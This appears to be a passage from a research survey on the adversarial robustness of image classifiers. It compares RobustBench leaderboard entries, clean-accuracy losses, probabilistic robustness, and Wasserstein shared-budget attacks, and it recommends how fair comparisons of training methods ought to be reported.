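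RobustBench therefore also accepts attacks designed for a particular defence and publishes the lowest result as the "best known robust accuracy". On the CIFAR-10 list, a network with an added operator called MeanSparse has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.3%, but ranks second because an attack adapted to the operator reduces its accuracy to 73.1%.

### What the leading networks owe to data and size

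The table shows selected entries from RobustBench's April 2026 CIFAR-10 list at 8/255. The two numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth in layers and its width relative to a basic network.

| Rank | Developers | Network | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |
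| 3 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| 5 | Wang, Pang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 10 | Wang, Pang and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 67 | Zhang, Yu and colleagues (TRADES) | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 79 | Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |

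The newest entries on this list date from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) gives the same leader for CIFAR-10 and places the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang, Pang and colleagues first on CIFAR-100. On the RobustBench list, that network has a clean accuracy of 75.2% and a robust accuracy of 42.7%, again with 50 million synthetic images.

Some developers submitted several versions of one method, which gives a rough idea of how much training data and network size affect the scores. Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 with and without extra photographs. The photographs raised robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9% and clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1%. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* trained three networks with the same number of synthetic images, 100 million. Robust accuracy was 58.5% for an 18-layer network, 63.4% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.1% for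 a WideResNet-70-16.

RobustBench doesn't list training compute, but attack times give some indication of it. On the same graphics card, Le and colleagues' attacks took roughly 20 to 40 times as long on the leading network as on a ResNet-18. Adversarial training uses the same kind of forward and backward passes, so each training image probably also takes far more compute on the larger network.

No title on either CIFAR list mentions a Wasserstein or Frank-Wolfe method, and WRM, FWDRO, UDR and FW-Adapt are all absent. Their absence is weak evidence about how good they are, because the lists contain only networks that someone has submitted or the maintainers have added. Bui and colleagues measured 54.5% under AutoAttack for UDR-TRADES on a WideResNet-34-10, which would rank 61st on CIFAR-10. The best listed network with that architecture and no extra data has 58.0%, so data and network size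 can't explain all of the gap between UDR-TRADES and the top of the list.

A leaderboard can't show how much of a score comes from the inner solver. Mądry and colleagues trained a network with PGD that has a robust accuracy of 44.0%. Rice, Wong and Kolter also used PGD, but their network has a robust accuracy of 53.4%. It was twice as wide, and they stopped training early. The 9.4-point difference is much larger than the effect Tsiligkaridis and Roberts found at this limit when they went from five PGD steps to ten. The list also has no columns for the solver, the number of steps or the training budget.

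### The missing baseline for clean accuracy

A RobustBench entry gives the robust network's clean accuracy, but not the clean accuracy the same architecture would reach with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added this comparison for 186 networks. Published results existed for exactly the same architecture for 90 of them, and Bunzel used a related architecture for another 94.

| List | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean under AutoAttack | Mean gap to ordinary training | Mean gap, exact matches only |
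|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points | −8.5 points |

Only two networks had higher clean accuracy than their baseline, each by 0.4 points. The gap is much larger if the baseline is the best ordinary classifier of any kind. On CIFAR-10, that classifier reaches 99.5%, while the ten most robust ℓ∞ networks average 93.7%.

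The matched gaps probably understate how much clean accuracy the leading networks lose to adversarial training. Those networks were trained on millions of synthetic images that the published baselines did not have, and some of the matched baselines are smaller networks. Bunzel, for example, matches WideResNet-70-16 with a WideResNet-40-8, whose accuracy is 95.3%. The leader's clean accuracy of 93.7% is only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary network on the RobustBench list, but that network is a WideResNet-28-10 trained with no extra data. Measuring the loss directly would require training the leader's architecture on the same 300 million images without an adversary.

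Bunzel's *VanillaBench* takes its robust accuracies from AutoAttack alone, so it lists the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10 rather than the network by Bartoldson and colleagues.

Some entries lose less clean accuracy by combining networks. MixedNUTS mixes the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one, and reaches 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is higher than that of the ordinary network on the list. But the improvement comes from using a second classifier, so it doesn't show that any inner solver preserves accuracy better.

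### Random changes and worst-case changes

PRBench, a benchmark by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), compares training methods on adversarial and probabilistic robustness. An image counts as a failure for adversarial robustness if any permitted small change to it fools the network. Its probabilistic robustness is the chance that the network still labels it correctly after a random permitted change. If one in a thousand permitted changes fools the network, the image counts as an adversarial failure but has a probabilistic robustness of 99.9%. In *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that probabilistic robustness is often more relevant in practice, because many applications can tolerate a small risk.

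They trained 222 networks, using 13 methods, seven data sets and ten architectures. Besides ordinary training, the methods fall into three groups:

- Six methods train against worst-case changes, including PGD and TRADES.
- Several methods train on random changes. Some minimise the average loss over random noise, and others give more weight to the highest losses in the sample.
- A hybrid method, AT-PR, uses PGD from several starting points to find a harmful change surrounded by a large region of other harmful changes, and trains on that.

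Suppose four random changes to an image give losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Their average is 2, but the average over the worst quarter is 5. Training that gives more weight to the highest losses gets closer to the worst case as the share of changes it counts shrinks, but it still relies on random draws to find that case.

In most cases, worst-case training outperformed training on random changes under both measures, with little or no added downside. Training on random changes did not generally provide adversarial robustness. This fits the linear theory, in which a random change in high dimensions hardly affects the prediction, so a network trained only on random changes rarely encounters harmful ones.

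There were two main exceptions. Methods that target random changes had higher clean accuracy and a smaller generalisation error (the difference between performance on training data and on new data). AT-PR combined these advantages with those of worst-case training, but took longer to train.

Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the generalisation error of adversarial training, but it is too loose to explain the size of these differences. If the network's smoothness constants all equal 1 and the perturbation limit is 8/255, the bound for a very large data set rises by about 1.4 with each training step. After two steps it exceeds 2.3, the cross-entropy of guessing among ten classes. About 94% of the bound would remain even if the perturbation limit were zero.

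PRBench doesn't settle the comparison of inner solvers either, because none of its methods uses Frank-Wolfe or a shared Wasserstein budget. It does include KL-PGD, which searches for input perturbations with the KL loss from TRADES and then trains on them with cross-entropy. Comparing KL-PGD with PGD training shows the effect of the search loss, because both train with cross-entropy.

### Measuring accuracy under a shared budget

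RobustBench and PRBench test each image separately, so neither measures accuracy against the stronger adversary that shares one budget across images. Bai and colleagues noted in 2023 that even papers that used such an adversary to motivate their training methods had tested their networks with pointwise attacks, which perturb each image separately. Their own attack, W-PGD, divides the shared budget among images according to the loss gradients.

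Le and colleagues instead measure the highest error rate that any distribution in the Wasserstein ball can produce. Robust accuracy is one minus this rate. Their Wasserstein distributional attack (WDA) first collects altered versions of each image, then determines how much probability to move to each version.

For the first stage, they designed a search that looks for the nearest misclassified point:

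1. For each correctly classified image, select the wrong labels with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10 there are three of them.
2. For each of these labels, take up to 16 steps of size ε/4 in the direction that raises its score most relative to the correct label's.
3. When the network first makes a mistake, halve the interval between the last correct point and the first wrong one eight times, to find a wrong point close to the decision boundary.
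4. Keep the closest wrong point found for any of the labels.

The second stage solves a linear program. Let wᵢ,z be the probability moved from image xᵢ to candidate z, one of which is the original image. The program is

maximise Σ wᵢ,z × 1{the network misclassifies z}

subject to: wᵢ,z ≥ 0, Σ_z wᵢ,z = 1/n for every image i, and Σ wᵢ,z d(xᵢ, z)^p ≤ ε^p

The equality ensures that all of an image's probability is assigned, and the last constraint is the shared budget. If each image has one wrong candidate, the solution is for the adversary to move the nearest images first until the budget runs out, splitting the last one if necessary.

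Suppose five images lie at distances 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 from the nearest point that the network misclassifies, in units of ε. The network already misclassifies the image at distance 0.

| Order p | Total budget for the five images | Spending | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | No image moves further than 1 | Moves the images at 0.5 and 1 | 40.0% |
| 2 | Squared distances of 5 | 0.25 + 1, then 3.75 of the 4 needed for the next image | 21.3% |
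| 1 | Distances of 5 | 0.5 + 1 + 2, then 1.5 of the 4 needed for the last image | 12.5% |

Results for real networks follow a similar pattern. Le and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 84.59% clean accuracy, using ℓ∞ distances and a radius of 8/255. The lowest accuracy they measured was 55.54% at p = ∞, 25.19% at p = 2 and 12.89% at p = 1.

No search was strongest at every order. At p = ∞, AutoAttack gave the lowest accuracy, while the nearest-point search gave 58.54%. At p = 2, the nearest-point search was the strongest, and candidates from AutoAttack left 34.96% of images correctly classified even though they took about 25 times as long to find. AutoAttack stops at any mistake within the limit, but an adversary with a shared budget needs the smallest perturbation that causes each mistake.

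W-PGD alone reduced accuracy to 46.71% at p = 2, and using its results as candidates for WDA lowered this to 31.42%. WDA can leave an image unchanged if fooling the network would use too much of the budget. It also adds candidates from a search with four times the radius and moves misclassified points closer to their originals by repeated halving. Averaged over each data set's networks, this halving alone lowered accuracy by 3 to 20 points for p = 1 and 2. Splitting images can't explain the drop from 46.71% to 31.42%, because its effect is negligible with 10,000 test images.

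WDA results are still upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. The nearest-point search takes 16 steps of ε/4, so it can't find mistakes more than 4ε from the original image. A longer search could lower the measured accuracies further. On CIFAR-10, however, 4ε is 32/255, or about 13% of the pixel range, so some answers counted as mistakes might be reasonable for the altered images.

The ranking of the networks can also change with the type of budget. The table compares four CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 8/255. The last two columns use WDA with the nearest-point search.

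| Network | Clean | AutoAttack, pointwise | W-PGD alone, p = 2 | WDA, p = 2 | WDA, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 58.7% | 42.6% | 28.5% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% | 52.3% | 34.7% | 21.7% |
| Xu and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 52.4% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Sehwag and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 84.6% | 55.5% | 46.7% | 25.2% | 12.9% |

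The WideResNet-28-10 network by Wang, Pang and colleagues is 3.4 points more accurate than the one by Xu and colleagues under pointwise attacks, but 6 points less accurate under WDA at p = 2. The network by Xu and colleagues was also more accurate under all the other attacks that Le and colleagues tried at p = 1 and p = 2. Its lead was negligible only under W-PGD.

A pointwise limit and a shared budget can rank two networks in opposite orders. Suppose network X's nearest mistakes for four images are at distances of 0.9, 0.9, 3 and 3, and network Y's are all at 1.1. With a pointwise limit of 1, X has a robust accuracy of 50% and Y has 100%. With an order-2 budget of the same size, X has 43% and Y has 17%. The pointwise score depends only on whether each distance exceeds the limit, while the shared-budget score also depends on how large the distances are.

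### Cross-entropy and the wrong ranking

WDA counts mistakes, while most training methods maximise and report a loss such as cross-entropy. As the earlier example of two models with similar cross-entropy showed, such a loss can rank networks differently from their accuracy. Le and colleagues' first theorem identifies the losses that always give the same ranking, for every data set, radius and pair of classifiers. They are exactly those of the form

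loss = b_y + a × 1{the classifier is wrong}, with a > 0

where b_y may depend on the correct label. This offset doesn't affect the ranking, because the adversary can't change labels and so the share of each label stays fixed.

The proof shows that the loss must be the same for any two correct answers. Otherwise, a classifier could make up for some mistakes with confident correct answers and rank above one that is always right but less confident. Cross-entropy has this problem because it rewards confidence. The DLR loss and the hinge loss, a common loss for linear classifiers, have it too.

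Their second theorem shows how large the disagreement can be. For cross-entropy and many similar losses, at any positive radius, a classifier with a robust error arbitrarily close to 100% can have a lower worst-case loss than one with a robust error of zero. The construction for p = 2 can use a single image and ten labels:

1. Model 1 is almost certain of the correct label everywhere except at one point, 1.005ε from the image. There it divides its probability between two labels and slightly prefers the wrong one.
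2. The adversary can afford to move 99% of the image's probability to that point, since 0.99 × 1.005² is about 1. Model 1 then has a robust error of 99%, but a worst-case cross-entropy of only about 0.69.
3. Model 2 gives all ten labels almost equal probability everywhere, with the correct one slightly ahead. It never makes a mistake, but its cross-entropy is about 2.30.

These models are artificial, and both theorems allow classifiers whose prediction changes at a single point. To find out whether robust accuracy and worst-case cross-entropy can also rank trained networks differently, Le and colleagues compared the ResNet-18 with eight other CIFAR-10 networks. One of the eight had higher robust accuracy than the ResNet-18 but also higher worst-case cross-entropy, at p = 1, 2 and ∞. The comparison used the whole test set, so the result doesn't depend on selecting particular images.

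They also constructed extreme cases by choosing one unaltered CIFAR-10 image for each pair of trained networks and treating it as the whole data set. One network misclassified the image, while the other correctly classified it and all the altered versions that the search had collected. The first network had a 100% error rate but the lower cross-entropy. Le and colleagues selected the images to produce this result, so it shows that ordinary networks can behave as in the theorem, but not how often they do.

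Cross-entropy can still be a good guide for finding candidate changes. A comparison of robustness should then count the mistakes each network makes on those candidates rather than rank the networks by loss.

### What a fair comparison must fix and report

The threat set has to be the same for all networks. Its description should include the norm, the order p, the radius and whether the radius limits a distance or a transport cost. The ranking of two networks can reverse between a pointwise and a shared budget, so a paper that proposes distributional training should test both. For a penalty method, the description should give the achieved budget instead of a radius, preferably throughout training.

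To isolate the effect of the solver, researchers should use the same architecture, activation function, training loss and images, including any synthetic ones, for every method, and give each method the same opportunity for tuning. They should also report the number of steps, step size and starting points, along with the trained networks' accuracy under a stronger attack than the one used in training.

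A comparison should report compute separately, both in hours on the same hardware and in forward and backward passes. Hours show how long training takes in practice, while the number of passes depends less on the quality of the code. Both should include extra work such as estimating sensitivities across the data set. The comparison also needs an ordinarily trained network with the same data and architecture, to show how much the adversary reduces clean accuracy.

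Pan's CIFAR-10 experiment follows an existing benchmark that fixes many of these choices. Every method trains a ResNet-18 for 100 passes at 8/255 and uses ten-step PGD on validation images to select the best pass. The selected models are then tested with strong attacks on the full test set. Under the constraint-relaxation attack, Pan's fast training method reached 50.44% accuracy and a multi-step PGD method reached 50.51%, both with a standard deviation of 0.16 between runs. Because both methods followed the same protocol, these scores show that they are about equally robust. Pan took the other methods' results from the benchmark instead of retraining them, so small differences in code could still affect the comparison.

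A score at one budget can be misleading, so the comparison should include a curve of accuracy against budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used such curves. For each image, it searched for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded, by repeatedly narrowing an interval. The measured pointwise accuracy at ε is then the share of images whose smallest budget is above ε. Curves are especially useful for networks designed for many attack strengths, such as Hou and Liu's.

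The same list of distances can produce curves for shared budgets, because WDA's nearest-first rule needs only the distance to each image's closest mistake. But the search must reach far enough, and any distance it overestimates makes the network look more robust than it is. In the four-image example, network Y's pointwise accuracy is 50 points higher than X's at a limit of 1 but 50 points lower at a limit of 1.2.
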